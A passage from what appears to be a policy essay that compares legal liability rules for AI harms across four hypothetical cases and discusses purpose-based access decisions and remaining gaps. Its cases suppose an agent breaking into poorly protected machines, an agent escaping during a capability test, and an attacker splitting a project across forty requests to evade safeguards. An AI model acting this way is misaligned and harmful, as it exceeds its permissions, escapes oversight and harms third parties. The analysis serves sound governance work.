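| A: criminal attacks a hospital | Binds the criminal, from the attempt onwards. Misses the chance to prevent it | Binds the developer, before release. Misses the criminal | Binds a large developer, before release. Misses the criminal and small developers | Binds the developer before release and the criminal from the attempt. Misses weaker models before the attack |
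| B: cost-cutting agent breaks in | Binds anyone who ignored a clear risk, after the break-in. Misses careful people | Binds the developer of a capable model, before release. Misses weaker models and the retailer's settings | Binds a large developer, before release. Misses small vendors and the retailer's settings | Binds the developer of a capable model before release and reckless people afterwards. Misses careful users of weaker models |
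| C: agent escapes a test | Binds reckless staff, after the escape. Misses accidents | Binds the developer, once a test shows the capability. Misses the first test | Binds a large developer, before the first test. Misses small laboratories | Binds the developer once a test shows the capability, and reckless staff afterwards. Misses the first test |
| D: attacker divides the work | Binds the attacker, from the attempt onwards. Misses the forty requests | May bind nobody. Misses the project if every model is below the threshold | Binds large developers, before release. Misses the pattern across companies | Binds the attacker, from the attempt onwards. Misses the forty requests |

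The entity-based rule is the crudest of the four, but it does best in Case C because a company's spending is known before it tests a model. A capability-based duty that waits for a test result comes too late if the agent escapes during that test. The capability-based rule would avoid this problem if it presumed that a large developer's untested models are above the threshold.

The capability-based rule may not apply in Case B, because getting into poorly protected machines takes little skill and much of the danger came from the retailer's settings.

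Case D is the most discouraging because the two-stage rule does no better there than criminal law alone. The rule's preventive half applies only to capable models, and the attacker may not need one. Rules that add up requests across accounts could help, but only if companies share records.

A joint rule would cover only Case A, because nobody has a bad purpose in Cases B and C, and the models in Case D may be too weak. The conduct in Case A is already a crime, so the joint rule would only lengthen the criminal's sentence.

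### Complexity, private judgement and remaining gaps

Each additional trigger adds a threshold that companies must check and lawyers can dispute. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that governing at many levels could spread resources thin and produce a patchwork of rules. An agency the size of the EU's AI Office would struggle to enforce duties on developers, app makers, cloud providers and users at once. A legislature could begin with containment duties for developers and permission limits for deployers, and postpone the rest until the agency has enough staff.

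Letting private companies judge purpose is a more serious problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. It also sells a security product, so it may be deciding whether its competitors get the best tools.

Officials wouldn't necessarily judge better than the companies, as the nationality order shows. They also lack the companies' information about how customers behave, and might not answer an application in two days. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set the criteria. It seems reasonable to let the company decide first, under published criteria, and to let refused applicants appeal to such a body.

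Even a two-stage rule does not cover cases where a weak model does harm that nobody intended, as in some versions of Case B. A legislature could cover these with a narrow permission rule for any agent that holds passwords and can change outside systems. The rule would require the deployer to limit which systems the agent can reach. It would apply to many harmless agents, but for most of them the deployer could comply by changing a few settings.
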